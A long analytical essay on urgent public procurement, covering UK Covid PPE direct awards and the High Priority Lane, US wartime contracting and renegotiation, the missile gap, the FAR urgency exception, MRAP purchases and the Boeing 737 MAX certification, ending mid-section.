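Public bodies normally advertise a contract and let suppliers compete for it, which takes at least 40 to 65 days. In a direct award, a public body gives the contract to a supplier of its choice without competition. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 allowed this in cases of extreme urgency, provided the events behind the urgency were unforeseeable, the public body had not caused the urgency, and there was no time even for a shortened competition. The purchase could cover only what was strictly necessary.

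The condition about time was easy to meet. Even a shortened competition gave suppliers about 15 days to bid, and the market moved so fast that PPE officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible after two weeks.

The conditions about foresight and blame are harder to apply. Nobody could have known that a new coronavirus would arrive that winter, but Hallett considers the breakdown of supply foreseeable and blames the state of the stockpile on poor management. On a strict reading, a government that had failed to prepare might have lost the right to buy quickly, and health workers would have suffered. A rule against self-made urgency seems more useful for deciding afterwards who should answer for the costs than for blocking the purchases.

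The exception covered only competition, and in March 2020 the Cabinet Office reminded buyers that they still had to keep proper records and publish a notice of each award within 30 days. All of the roughly 400 PPE contracts that the Department of Health and Social Care signed were direct awards, compared with an estimated 7% of British public contracts in 2019. The department was late in publishing 94% of the notices for the direct PPE awards it had made by early October. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said the approach was to "deal with any legal headaches later". Late notices did little harm in April, when officials were searching for masks, but they were harder to excuse by the autumn because the department had stopped looking for new suppliers on 30 June.

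### How an offer became a contract

On 23 March Cabinet Office officials warned the health department not to appeal to the public for PPE unless it had a system for sorting the replies. Hancock and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, decided to make the appeal anyway, and Hancock issued it on 10 April. In about 15 weeks, some 15,000 suppliers made 25,000 offers. Hancock defends the appeal by arguing that any increase in offers was worth having. Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, suspected that the appeal had produced very little compared with bringing the industry together in a room, as officials had done for ventilators.

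An offer had to pass through eight steps, each with its own team. The main ones were:

- **Triage.** Officials sorted the offers, most of which came through an online form, and set aside those that did not look credible.
- **Technical assurance.** Specialists compared the supplier's certificates and specifications with the safety rules. Forged certificates were common enough to be a serious problem, and an untrained buyer could not easily spot them.
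- **Due diligence.** Officials checked the company's background and the risk of fraud, generally within 24 to 48 hours. From April they had four hours for a promising offer.
- **Closing.** Another team negotiated the price and terms, and often had to finish checks that earlier teams had left incomplete.
- **Approval.** An accounting officer, a senior official responsible for the proper use of public money, decided whether to go ahead. Two people handled the offers below £100 million and a third took the larger ones.

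The accounting officers considered four offers on an average day and as many as 11 on a busy one, each with up to a dozen documents. The Treasury had asked them to try not to pay more than 25% above the average price at the time. Officers could use that average to spot a single bad deal, but because it came from recent purchases, they could not use it to tell whether the government was overpaying on all of them.

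On one day in May, about 2,400 offers were waiting for examination and 6,063 were under assessment. Another 577 were with the technical team, 371 were in negotiation and three were about to become contracts. No step could begin until the one before it had finished, so even good offers took weeks. Chris Hall, one of the managers, wrote in April that officials had "designed the least efficient process possible". Hallett thinks running several steps at once would probably have been better. That would have saved time without dropping any check, since much of the delay came from queues and handovers.

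In April 2020, senior officials asked buyers to "take slightly more risk on due diligence", and the Treasury approved. Much of the checking therefore took place in warehouses, after the government had committed to buying. On 9 April, about 4.5 million items were already waiting for inspection. By December, only about 42% of the 30 billion items the government held or expected had passed. By April 2022, inspectors had checked nearly all of the stock and ruled out 7.5% of it for use in health and social care.

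The Welsh health service kept its checks but made them quicker. A laboratory looked at products before the service awarded a contract, and suppliers had 24 hours to answer the laboratory's questions. The service awarded 35 contracts and later terminated two, though it was buying on a far smaller scale. The government made its order for ventilators from the manufacturer Dyson conditional on the regulator's approval, so that engineers could start work without committing the government to an unchecked machine. Ministers encouraged the purchase, but assessors judged the design less clinically viable than others, and Dyson did not get a contract.

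### The High Priority Lane

As the shortage grew, people with PPE to sell or donate began writing directly to ministers, MPs and senior officials. These "referrers" passed the offers on to the buying team and then asked, often repeatedly, what had happened to them. Some suppliers threatened to complain to ministers or the press. Emily Lawson, the NHS England director then working on PPE supply, decided in March to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox, where staff could deal with them first and keep the referrers informed.

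The team behind the mailbox was called the High Priority and VIP Assessment Team. Max Cairnduff, who took charge of it in April, removed "VIP" from the name because he thought it gave the wrong impression. The lane operated until May. At its height, the team had 38 of the buying operation's roughly 508 officials, including some of the more experienced ones.

Offers in the lane faced less demanding criteria at triage. The team tried to contact each supplier within 24 hours, and a caseworker gave feedback that helped suppliers improve incomplete offers. After triage, these offers went through the same eight steps and due diligence as any other, but often sooner.

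Hospitals' urgent need for gowns had become confused with officials' urgent need to answer important people, but a minister could wait a week for a reply without anyone being infected as a result. Officials defended the lane as less harmful than the alternative, because it kept the referrers from disrupting everyone else. That is a fair point, but a standard reply to every referrer would also have prevented that disruption. The lane also caused disruption of its own. An internal update in April recorded that "VIP escalation is obstructing progress of more viable opportunities".

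The case of Meller Designs, a fashion company, shows how a connection to a minister could matter even if the minister did not choose the supplier. Its owner, David Meller, was a friend of the Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove and had donated to Gove's 2016 campaign for the Conservative leadership. Meller emailed Gove's office on 19 March 2020, wrote again after hearing nothing, and spoke to Gove and another minister, Lord Agnew, on 26 March. Gove asked his staff to make sure somebody was following up such offers, but did not check the company or monitor whether it won contracts. Officials still called the offer a "VIP" request in their documents and noted that Meller had "Michael Gove's ear". The company won seven contracts worth about £164 million.

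Gove told the inquiry that he had "no influence whatsoever" and that no minister decided on contracts. He had worried, correctly, that the system was too slow. Ministers can also point out that the lane was open to their opponents. Rachel Reeves, then a Labour shadow minister, referred about 20 suppliers to Gove. He asked officials to look at them closely, and the officials rejected them all.

### Whether the lane found better suppliers

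The main argument for the lane was that its offers were better. Cairnduff, Hall and Wood all said so from experience. The lane accounted for 31% of the department's PPE contracts but 49% of the spending on them, or £4.2 billion.

Suppliers in the lane were about 12 times as likely as others to win a contract. (Hallett says 13, apparently from rounded percentages.) That alone does not show favouritism, since better offers should win more often. But if their offers were better, their contracts should have turned out at least as well as other suppliers' contracts, and the department's data suggest that they did not.

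| | In the lane | Outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that won a contract | 54 of 430 (13%) | 160 of 15,194 (1%) |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 13 (11%) | 73 (28%) |
| Average unit price for each type of PPE | Higher | Lower |
| Contracts with a quality problem after final checks | 21 of 117 (18%) | 19 of 257 (7%) |

The share of contracts that went to manufacturers matters because each intermediary adds a profit margin and makes it harder for the buyer to see where the goods come from. Whether the supplier was a manufacturer is unknown for 9% of contracts in the lane and 23% of the others. Even if all the unknown contracts in the lane were with manufacturers, the lane's share would rise only to about 20%, still well below 28%.

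The price comparison is much weaker evidence. It covers 262 contracts for single items and does not account for differences in date, specification and delivery. Officials probably accepted lane offers earlier on average, when prices were higher. Jonathan Marron, a senior official in the department, also argued that buyers needed intermediaries because the intermediaries knew the market better than the department did.

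The department recorded problems with a larger share of lane contracts than of other contracts. The problems ranged from incorrect paperwork to the wrong equipment. Some were minor, and officials resolved them. The last row of the table covers only the quality problems that remained when checks ended in June 2023, and lane contracts still did worse.

Early purchases were riskier anyway, so these figures cannot prove that the lane caused the poor results. They are still evidence against the belief that a well-connected referrer was a sign of a good supplier. Nearly two-thirds of the 33 referrers who gave the inquiry relevant evidence had not checked the supplier they recommended, which also counts against that belief.

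### Favourable treatment and corruption

Hallett found "no evidence of cronyism or corruption" in the final decisions by ministers and officials to award or reject contracts, but she also found that the lane gave some suppliers favourable treatment. The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages. Even if an accounting officer judged every offer on its merits, a supplier with friends in government would have had a better chance of reaching that officer.

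Of the 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 had a connection with the governing Conservative Party and none with any other party. Hallett calls this an appearance of bias but found no evidence that anyone had planned it. Most referrals came through ministers' offices, so one would expect an excess of Conservative contacts. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) attributes the lane to a lack of readiness "rather than ill-intention".

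Pressure seems to have affected the judgement of people with no personal interest in the result. In April 2020 Cairnduff suggested that if two offers were equally good, the VIP one should get some extra weight. The technical assurance team refused. Cairnduff told the inquiry that he had been wrong and had "lost perspective" under a mass of cases.

Hallett withheld a chapter on PPE Medpro, which won two PPE contracts, when the rest of the report was published on 14 July 2026. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026), this was to protect a criminal investigation. The restriction lasts until any criminal proceedings end, unless it is changed or lifted earlier.

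### Where the £10 billion went

Even if everything bought through the lane had been useless, it would account for £4.2 billion of the waste, less than half of the total, though it attracted most of the public anger. The department estimates that it lost £256 million to fraud, under 3% of the waste. Poor quality was a bigger problem than fraud. The department classed 3.86 billion items as unfit to send on to health and care workers and considered £2.6 billion of public money to be at risk. If all of that money were lost, it would make up about a quarter of the waste.

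Much of the rest seems to come from buying too much. Three government teams and the health service's usual purchasing company each bought as much as they could, sometimes competing with one another. Most hospital trusts had no electronic record of how quickly they used PPE, so forecasters had to guess, and they guessed high. Until May the central buyers could not track when their purchases would arrive, so they could easily buy more to cover a shortage that shipments already on their way would relieve. By June the forecasts showed that the buyers were on course to buy far more than the country needed.

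Some of this excess was sensible insurance. A buyer who does not know how many gowns hospitals need should order generously, because a spare gown costs only a few pounds and a shortage can lead to deaths. The avoidable part came from failing to keep count of orders and deliveries. A shared list would not have delayed any purchases, and Hallett considers better information systems essential to avoiding waste on this scale.

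### The reviews

The Treasury was the only outside reviewer that could have stopped a purchase in time, but it seldom had the information it needed. In March 2020 the office of Stephen Barclay, the minister in charge of public spending, expressed "deep discomfort" about a $20 million order that had undergone little due diligence. Barclay approved it after hearing that only two weeks of stock remained, which was reasonable given what he had been told.

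Officials kept pressing for quick approval when they had less excuse for it. In July they gave Agnew less than a day to approve more than £1 billion for testing laboratories. He complained that everyone had known for three and a half months that testing was vital. In January 2021 Barclay was still objecting to "last minute or retrospective requests". That winter the Treasury refused to approve £13 billion of PPE spending retrospectively, which created an irregularity in the department's accounts but did not recover the money.

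The first major outside review came in November 2020, about six months after the lane closed. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported that about one in ten suppliers in the lane had won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. It also found that officials had often failed to record who had referred an offer. The report brought the lane to wide public attention, but the department had placed its orders long before.

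In January 2022, after a challenge by the campaign groups Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, the High Court held that the lane was unlawful. The court found that it breached the duty to treat offers equally, which applied even when the government awarded contracts without competition. However, the judge thought that the suppliers in question would very probably have won their contracts anyway and granted no remedy, so the contracts stood. The ruling still made the lane hard to defend as a model for the next emergency.

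In October 2025, more than five years after the contract, the High Court ordered PPE Medpro to repay about £122 million for 25 million surgical gowns because the company had not shown that they were properly sterile. The company had begun appointing administrators the day before, so the government might never receive much of the money. The civil ruling concerned a breach of contract and did not decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

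Recovery has generally been slow. By December 2024 the department's anti-fraud unit had recovered about £63 million, a quarter of the estimated loss to fraud. A year later Tom Hayhoe, the government's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, reported that legal claims worth £325 million were still under way and that a further £95 million might be recovered. He also supported the department's plan to drop claims worth £762 million because they were unlikely to succeed. Checking a supplier before paying it is much cheaper than suing it years later, particularly if the company has few assets left.

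Hallett's report followed in July 2026, more than six years after the lane closed. It recommends that no future government set up such a lane and that officials judge all offers by the same objective criteria. It also recommends that health departments and treasuries agree in advance how they will examine emergency spending, so that they don't have to devise a procedure when stocks are already low.

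### Urgent awards under the new law

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in February 2025. It still allows direct awards in an emergency, but public bodies must now publish a notice before and after making one. They must also assess conflicts of interest and use a central digital platform. A new Procurement Review Unit can investigate breaches. Ministers can separately authorize direct awards by regulation when necessary to protect life or public safety.

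The earlier notice is probably the most useful change, since it lets outsiders object while the decision is still open. It will help only if officials publish it on time, and a digital platform does not guarantee that. Scotland had required such a platform for years, but its health service still published 80% of its notices for direct PPE awards late.

The government had begun to prepare for the next emergency before Hallett reported. In its Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of March 2026, it promised stockpiles that cover social care and a wider range of diseases, and regular use of older stock before it expires. Hallett welcomed this but objected that some improvements might not arrive until 2030. In April 2025 a new order of gloves had taken about a year to arrive, and in September 2025 the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still short of supplies. The inquiry normally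 asks governments to respond to its recommendations within six months, in this case by mid-January 2027.

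## American war contracts, from the Second World War to Iraq

The British government had to sue suppliers of protective equipment to get money back, and the public learned about the High Priority Lane only after it had closed. The United States faced a much larger version of this problem in the Second World War and handled it better. It gave up competitive bidding almost completely, but senators investigated the contracts while the work was under way, and a new law let the government take back excessive profits.

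In peacetime the army and navy normally had to advertise a contract and accept the lowest suitable bid. Congress loosened this rule in the summer of 1940. In December 1941, less than two weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it let the president set the rule aside. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, told buyers to negotiate contracts instead of inviting bids.

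There was a good case for negotiating contracts instead of advertising for bids. Advertising took weeks, and the lowest bidder might already have more orders than it could fill. A car maker that had never built a tank also had no idea what one would cost, so its bid would have been a guess. But its negotiated price was a guess too, and the company had a reason to guess high because it would lose money if the price was too low.

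### The Truman Committee

One of the two replacement checks was already operating when bidding ended. Early in 1941 Senator Harry Truman of Missouri heard stories of mismanagement in the first $10 billion of defence contracts and travelled 10,000 miles to tour military bases. According to *The Truman Committee*, a Senate history, he found contractors earning a fixed profit however inefficiently they worked. Time magazine reported that workers at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, sat idle on full pay while expensive equipment deteriorated.

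On 1 March 1941 the Senate set up a special committee with Truman as chairman and an initial budget of $15,000. Senior officers opposed it because a similar committee in the Civil War had interfered with President Lincoln's conduct of the war. Truman had his committee examine costs, delays and quality and stay out of strategy, which probably helps explain why the armed forces tolerated it.

Some of the Truman Committee's findings concerned danger to soldiers as well as money. *Portraits in Oversight*, from the Levin Center, reports that the Carnegie-Illinois Steel Corporation sold faulty steel for ships and falsified its quality records, and that student pilots died in aircraft with defective Curtiss-Wright engines. In December 1942 the Justice Department charged the Anaconda Wire and Cable Company and five employees with supplying defective wire for combat use. Defense Media Network's *Senator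 Harry S Truman and the Truman Committee* traces that case to the committee's work. The steel case shows why outside investigators were useful even where a check supposedly existed, since a buyer who relied on the company's own records would not have learned that the steel was faulty.

The committee held 432 hearings and issued 51 reports. Nobody seems to have shown how to derive the $10 billion to $15 billion that people often credit it with saving, and Time attributes its figure only to "some reports". The better argument for the committee is that it reported during the war, when the army could still change a contract or reject a batch of steel.

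### Renegotiation

Boyd's 1943 article *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation* explains that the Renegotiation Act of April 1942 allowed the secretary of war, the secretary of the navy or the chairman of the Maritime Commission to require a contractor or subcontractor to renegotiate the price if they thought it had made excessive profits, or was likely to. They could also withhold payments or recover money already paid.

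Suppose a company agreed to make shells for $10 each, expecting them to cost $9. After a year of practice they cost only $6, so its profit per shell rose from $1 to $4. Officials could let production start at once at the estimated price of $10 and correct the price when the real costs were known. They usually reviewed a company's war business for a whole year rather than contract by contract, so that a loss on one contract could offset a gain on another.

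Officials identified more than $10 billion in excessive profits. Wartime taxes would have taken most of that anyway, so the government's net gain was a few billion dollars. The average contractor may not have been profiteering. The House Naval Affairs Committee studied contracts from before the Act, and Time's *U.S. At War* called the results "far from shocking". The 1,228 most important contractors reported profits of $288 million on contracts worth $3.9 billion, or about 7%. However, fewer than half of the companies that received the committee's questionnaire had answered it, and companies with excessive profits had the least reason to answer.

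Renegotiation could recover excess profit but not money lost to waste. A company that carelessly spent $9 making a shell that should have cost $6 had no excess profit to return. Renegotiation could also encourage waste, because a company that expected to lose its extra profit had less reason to cut costs. Officials tried to counter this by letting efficient companies keep more of their profit.

Contractors also objected that the law was unfair because it applied to some contracts they had signed before it was passed and did not at first define "excessive". The Supreme Court upheld it in *Lichter v. United States* in 1948. Justice Harold Burton, who wrote the opinion, presented the Act as a way to arm the country without giving up private enterprise. He was not quite neutral, because he had served on the Truman Committee, as the membership list in the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special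 Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* shows.

Congress later limited renegotiation to larger contractors by raising the threshold from $100,000 to $500,000. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation Act of 1951*, officials had calculated that the lower limit would mean about five times as much work but bring in very little extra money. Experienced staff were scarce, so it made sense to check fewer companies and to check them properly.

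### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next three years American politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in missiles. They argued that the United States had to build quickly because a rival was already doing so. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy made the same argument about AI.

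Nobody in Washington knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and forecasts of its missile force fell by more than 90% in four years. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the forecasts in a 1968 paper that the agency filed under *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles, at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
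| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Even the last figure was slightly too high. (The first row counts missiles and the others count launchers. A CIA history (1975) explains that analysts switched in late 1959 because launchers mattered more militarily.)

The analysts knew fairly well how the missile performed, because they could monitor its tests, but had very little evidence of how many the Soviet Union was making. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, drafted an unusually frank note for the agency's director. He wrote that if the weapon had been less important, the analysts would have declined to give numbers until they had better evidence. Because the threat was important, they gave a precise-looking forecast that the evidence did not support. They also reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile bases did not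 show that there were none. This was reasonable while they could not see most of the country, but it meant that finding no bases could not lower the estimate.

According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful spy satellite mission, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty, and a mission in late 1961 ruled out large numbers of ICBMs hidden in Siberia. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where such missiles were likely to be. They had found only five confirmed or possible ICBM sites. Their estimate that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), concluded that Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a better one.

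The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed and put the number of launchers at about 50, rising to about 250 by mid-1963. The Air Force stood to receive many of the missiles the United States would buy in response. The Army, which did not, had often dissented with lower estimates. These patterns do not prove bad faith, but they are a good reason not to let the service that wants the weapons estimate the threat.

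In the meantime the United States had expanded its Atlas and Titan missile programmes and built bases for them while it was still testing the missiles. It had also sent shorter-range missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey. In March 1961 Kennedy, by then president, asked Congress for ten more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for the capacity to build the new Minuteman missile twice as fast. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters the month before that there was no missile gap. By the end of the year the United States had about 60 ICBMs, several times as many as the Soviet Union.

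Not all of this was wasted. Minuteman and Polaris were good weapons that served for years, and the Soviet Union did have more than a thousand ICBMs by about 1970. It also already had some 250 to 300 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe and other nearby targets. The clearest loss was on the hurried first generation. By 1965 the Air Force had retired every Atlas and first-version Titan, around 180 launchers in all, some after less than three years in service. A buyer who had waited for the satellite pictures could have skipped many of them, but in 1958 nobody knew that the pictures would come so soon or be so reassuring.

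### The urgency exception today

The government's purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), again makes competition the normal procedure. An exception for "unusual and compelling urgency" lets an agency limit the number of suppliers it approaches if the government would otherwise be "seriously injured, financially or otherwise". The agency must still ask as many suppliers as is practicable. It cannot justify the exception by its own lack of planning or by a budget that is about to expire, both common causes of self-made urgency.

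The agency has to justify the decision in writing. *FAR Overhaul*, the version now in use, requires the justification to cover, among other things:

- whether and how much delay would harm the government, with data, an estimated cost or some other rationale
- why the purchase requires the exception
- what the agency did to find other suppliers, and which ones expressed interest
- why the price is fair and reasonable
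- what the agency could do to allow competition next time.

A contracting officer can approve a justification for a contract of up to $900,000, and larger contracts need more senior approval. Officials can write and approve the justification after the award if doing it first would cause unreasonable delay. This is sensible in an emergency such as a fire, but it means the official is defending a decision already made. The agency generally has to publish the justification within 30 days of the award, so the official cannot put it off for long.

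The contract may last only as long as the urgent work requires and the agency needs to arrange a competitive replacement. For all but small contracts, it also may not exceed one year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances.

Congress ordered the one-year limit in 2008, after complaints that emergency contracts in Iraq and after Hurricane Katrina had continued long after there was time for competition. After the hurricane in 2005, the Federal Emergency Management Agency hired four large engineering firms to provide temporary housing without seeking bids. Its acting director promised that October to rebid the contracts, but the firms were still working under them the next year. The Civilian Agency Acquisition Council and Defense Acquisition Regulations Council added the limit to the FAR in 2009. The Department of Homeland Security's stricter rule, reproduced in Counsel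 Stack's *Federal Acquisition Regulations System*, allows 150 days unless a senior official finds exceptional circumstances.

The Trump administration began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025 to remove anything neither required by law nor essential. The urgency exception barely changed. Schwabe's *Part 6—Competition Requirements* (2025), a line-by-line comparison, shows that the new wording is shorter but keeps the same test of serious injury, permission to write the justification afterwards and one-year limit.

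The Pentagon has used the new text since 1 February 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 6*. The examples of urgency in its guidance include fires, floods, essential repairs to aircraft, and purchase requests with a high-priority code in the military supply system. The last example is weaker because the unit that wants the goods helps to decide the code.

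A proposed change in who approves the contracts may matter more. In June 2026 the council responsible for the FAR proposed letting contracting officers at the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard approve awards of up to $10 million to a single supplier, as Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains. The limit at other agencies would stay at $900,000. The written justification would still have to cover the same points, but many more military contracts could be awarded without a second official having to read it.

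### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined urgent contracts at the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2014) reported that the Pentagon had committed $12.5 billion under the urgency exception to competitive bidding in fiscal years 2010 to 2012. Across the three agencies, urgent contracts accounted for less than 1% to about 12% of spending without competition. The auditors found that the agencies had mostly used the exception properly in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Government Executive's *Urgency Exceptions for War-Zone Contracts Mostly Justified, GAO Finds* (2014). But they also found that some records were too unreliable to show how often agencies had used it.

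The rules also did not make clear whether extending a contract past the one-year limit needed the agency head's approval. Ten of the 34 contracts in GAO's sample ran for more than a year, eight of them because officials had extended them later. In 2015, DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Clarification on Justification for Urgent Noncompetitive Awards Exceeding One Year* required approval whether a contract exceeded a year when it was awarded or because of a later extension.

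A later audit, GAO's *DHS Contracts*, found a similar problem at Homeland Security. Officials were supposed to revise the justification for an urgent contract when its cost rose, but MeriTalk's *GAO Sees Opportunities to Improve DHS Contract Oversight* reports that they did not always do so. So officials seem to be reasonably honest about whether a need is urgent at the start, but worse at checking later whether it is still urgent and whether the contract still matches its justification.

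### Waste in Iraq and Afghanistan

Congress created the Commission on Wartime Contracting to examine spending on contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), estimated that the United States had lost between $31 billion and $60 billion to waste and fraud. Total payments to contractors were about $206 billion, according to KETR, a Texas radio station, so the estimated loss was between 15% and 29% of those payments.

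The commission reached this range by multiplying the total by assumed rates of 10% to 20% for waste and 5% to 9% for fraud, rather than by adding up bad contracts. The low rates give about $21 billion in waste and $10 billion in fraud, and the high rates about $41 billion and $19 billion. Dov Zakheim, one of the commissioners, gave PBS much the same split and defined waste as money that nobody needed to spend.

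The fraud rate has a rather weak basis. In an earlier report, summarized by beSpacific (2011), the commission took a figure of 7% from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, whose survey asked about revenue lost to fraud generally. Fraud could easily be worse in war zones. The range is best read as the informed judgement of people who had spent nearly three years on the subject, and the true figure could lie outside it.

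The commission mostly named causes other than haste, including poor planning, lax oversight, corruption, attempting too much, treating contractors as if they were free, and ignoring local conditions. Investigators warned that inadequate planning put at risk the entire $11.4 billion for nearly 900 buildings for the Afghan security forces. Urgency may explain why an army has too few contract managers in the first year of a war, but it is a poor explanation in the eighth. The urgency exception does not stop an agency from hiring more.

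### Mine-resistant vehicles

Defenders of speed usually cite the rushed purchase of mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs). Roadside bombs were killing American troops in Humvees, whose flat undersides took the full force of a blast. MRAPs sit higher and have V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. The programme eventually produced 27,000 vehicles for $45 billion, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*, or about $1.7 million each.

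The Pentagon kept the checks but shortened them. In January 2007 it gave contracts to nine companies, ordered at least four vehicles from each for testing, and accepted only technology that already worked. It then placed large orders while blast and road tests continued, and used the results to decide which designs to buy more of and what to fix. This preserved some competition and meant the Pentagon could find a bad design before it made up the whole fleet. The approach still missed some problems. The heavy vehicles suited Iraqi roads but struggled on rough Afghan tracks, and in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter model.

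The evidence on lives saved is less clear than the vehicles' reputation suggests. About a year into the programme, the casualty rate was 6% for troops in MRAPs and 22% for those in armoured Humvees, a large difference even if they faced somewhat different attacks. Breaking Defense (2012) reported a stronger claim by Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official, that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than those in Humvees. This cannot be literally true, because it would mean that at least 13 in 14 people in the Humvees died. Carter probably meant that the risk of death was 14 times lower.

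Tadjdeh reports in *The MRAP* that the programme office also claimed MRAPs had saved 40,000 lives. American deaths in Iraq from all causes never exceeded about 900 a year, even before the vehicles arrived in large numbers, so the figure is very hard to believe.

The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared the casualties of army units before and after they received different vehicles. For infantry units, replacing unarmoured vehicles with armoured Humvees saved one life for every seven vehicles, at $1 million to $2 million per life, according to a passage quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*. But replacing armoured Humvees with MRAPs, which cost several times as much, did not noticeably reduce deaths further.

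Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who had campaigned for MRAPs, replied that the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan had not looked at what caused each death or how well each vehicle survived. He wanted to compare deaths per attack. Rohlfs and Sullivan answered that vehicles also change when, where and how attacks happen. If troops in safer vehicles take more dangerous roads, or insurgents respond with bigger bombs, deaths per attack can fall while a unit loses as many people as before.

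This is a good reason to count a unit's total deaths, but it does not settle whether the MRAPs were worth buying. A unit that can use a dangerous road benefits even if its casualties stay the same. Commanders may also have sent the first MRAPs to the units in most danger, which would make the vehicles look less effective than they were unless the economists fully corrected for it. But if the government were willing to spend $10 million to save a life, the programme would have had to save 4,500 lives to pay for itself, or fewer if it also prevented many serious injuries. The government could have bought far more armoured Humvees for the same money.

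Gayl also complained about the delay that preceded the rush. Marine commanders in Iraq had asked for 1,169 of these vehicles in February 2005, more than two years before Gates made them a priority. An article in Small Wars Journal attributes the delay to resistance inside the Pentagon, where officials typically objected first to the purchase price and left out the cost of casualties. An early order of that size would have cost roughly $2 billion at the programme's later average price, and would have let the Pentagon see how the vehicles performed in combat before deciding whether to buy 27,000.

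## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling airliner, after its European rival Airbus began offering a more economical aircraft. Boeing's reason to hurry was only commercial, whereas American troops in Iraq needed safer vehicles at once because roadside bombs were killing them. Two of the new 737s crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of this software before the first crash.

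The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report relies heavily on Boeing's emails and test records, and the Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the software.

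### A rival's aircraft

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency from new engines. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. In spring 2011, according to the New York Times, the head of American Airlines told Boeing he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years. In August 2011 Boeing launched a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that developing it would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

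Boeing risked losing customers by waiting. Passengers had much less to lose from a delay, because airlines could get similar fuel savings by buying from Airbus. Most of the benefit of speed would therefore go to Boeing, while passengers and crews would bear the risk of a mistake.

Managers made sure employees felt the pressure. They kept a countdown clock in a conference room for milestones such as the first flight, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, recalled "the value of a day" as one of its mantras. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory, warned that the pace of production was harming quality, and told a manager that the military would stop work over such problems. Pierson testified that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

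The House committee concluded that cost and schedule pressure had undermined safety. Its evidence of pressure is strong but does not directly show that the schedule caused the software flaw. Certification took more than five years, from January 2012 to March 2017. Boeing's promise to airlines about pilot training is much more clearly connected to the flaw.

### The promise of no simulator training

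Pilots who fly one version of an airliner need some training before they fly another. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decides how much. At Level A, pilots only read about the differences, at Level B, they can take a course on a computer, and higher levels can require a simulator.

Boeing made Level B a design objective for the MAX. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and an option on another 191 aircraft, so that decision could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. (By January 2020 the crashes had cost it almost $19 billion.)

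The goal had a sensible basis. If a new aircraft handles like the old one, airlines save money and pilots who fly both are less likely to confuse them. But Boeing told the public in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning that assumption. Two years later, the FAA provisionally approved a course that took about two hours.

By then the goal of avoiding simulator training had affected the design. In 2013 an engineer suggested a system that would calculate the aircraft's speed independently to check the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might lead to simulator training. The same year, employees decided to describe the new flight-control software as an addition to an existing system because they feared that calling it new would bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2017 Mark Forkner,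 the chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote of a possible simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

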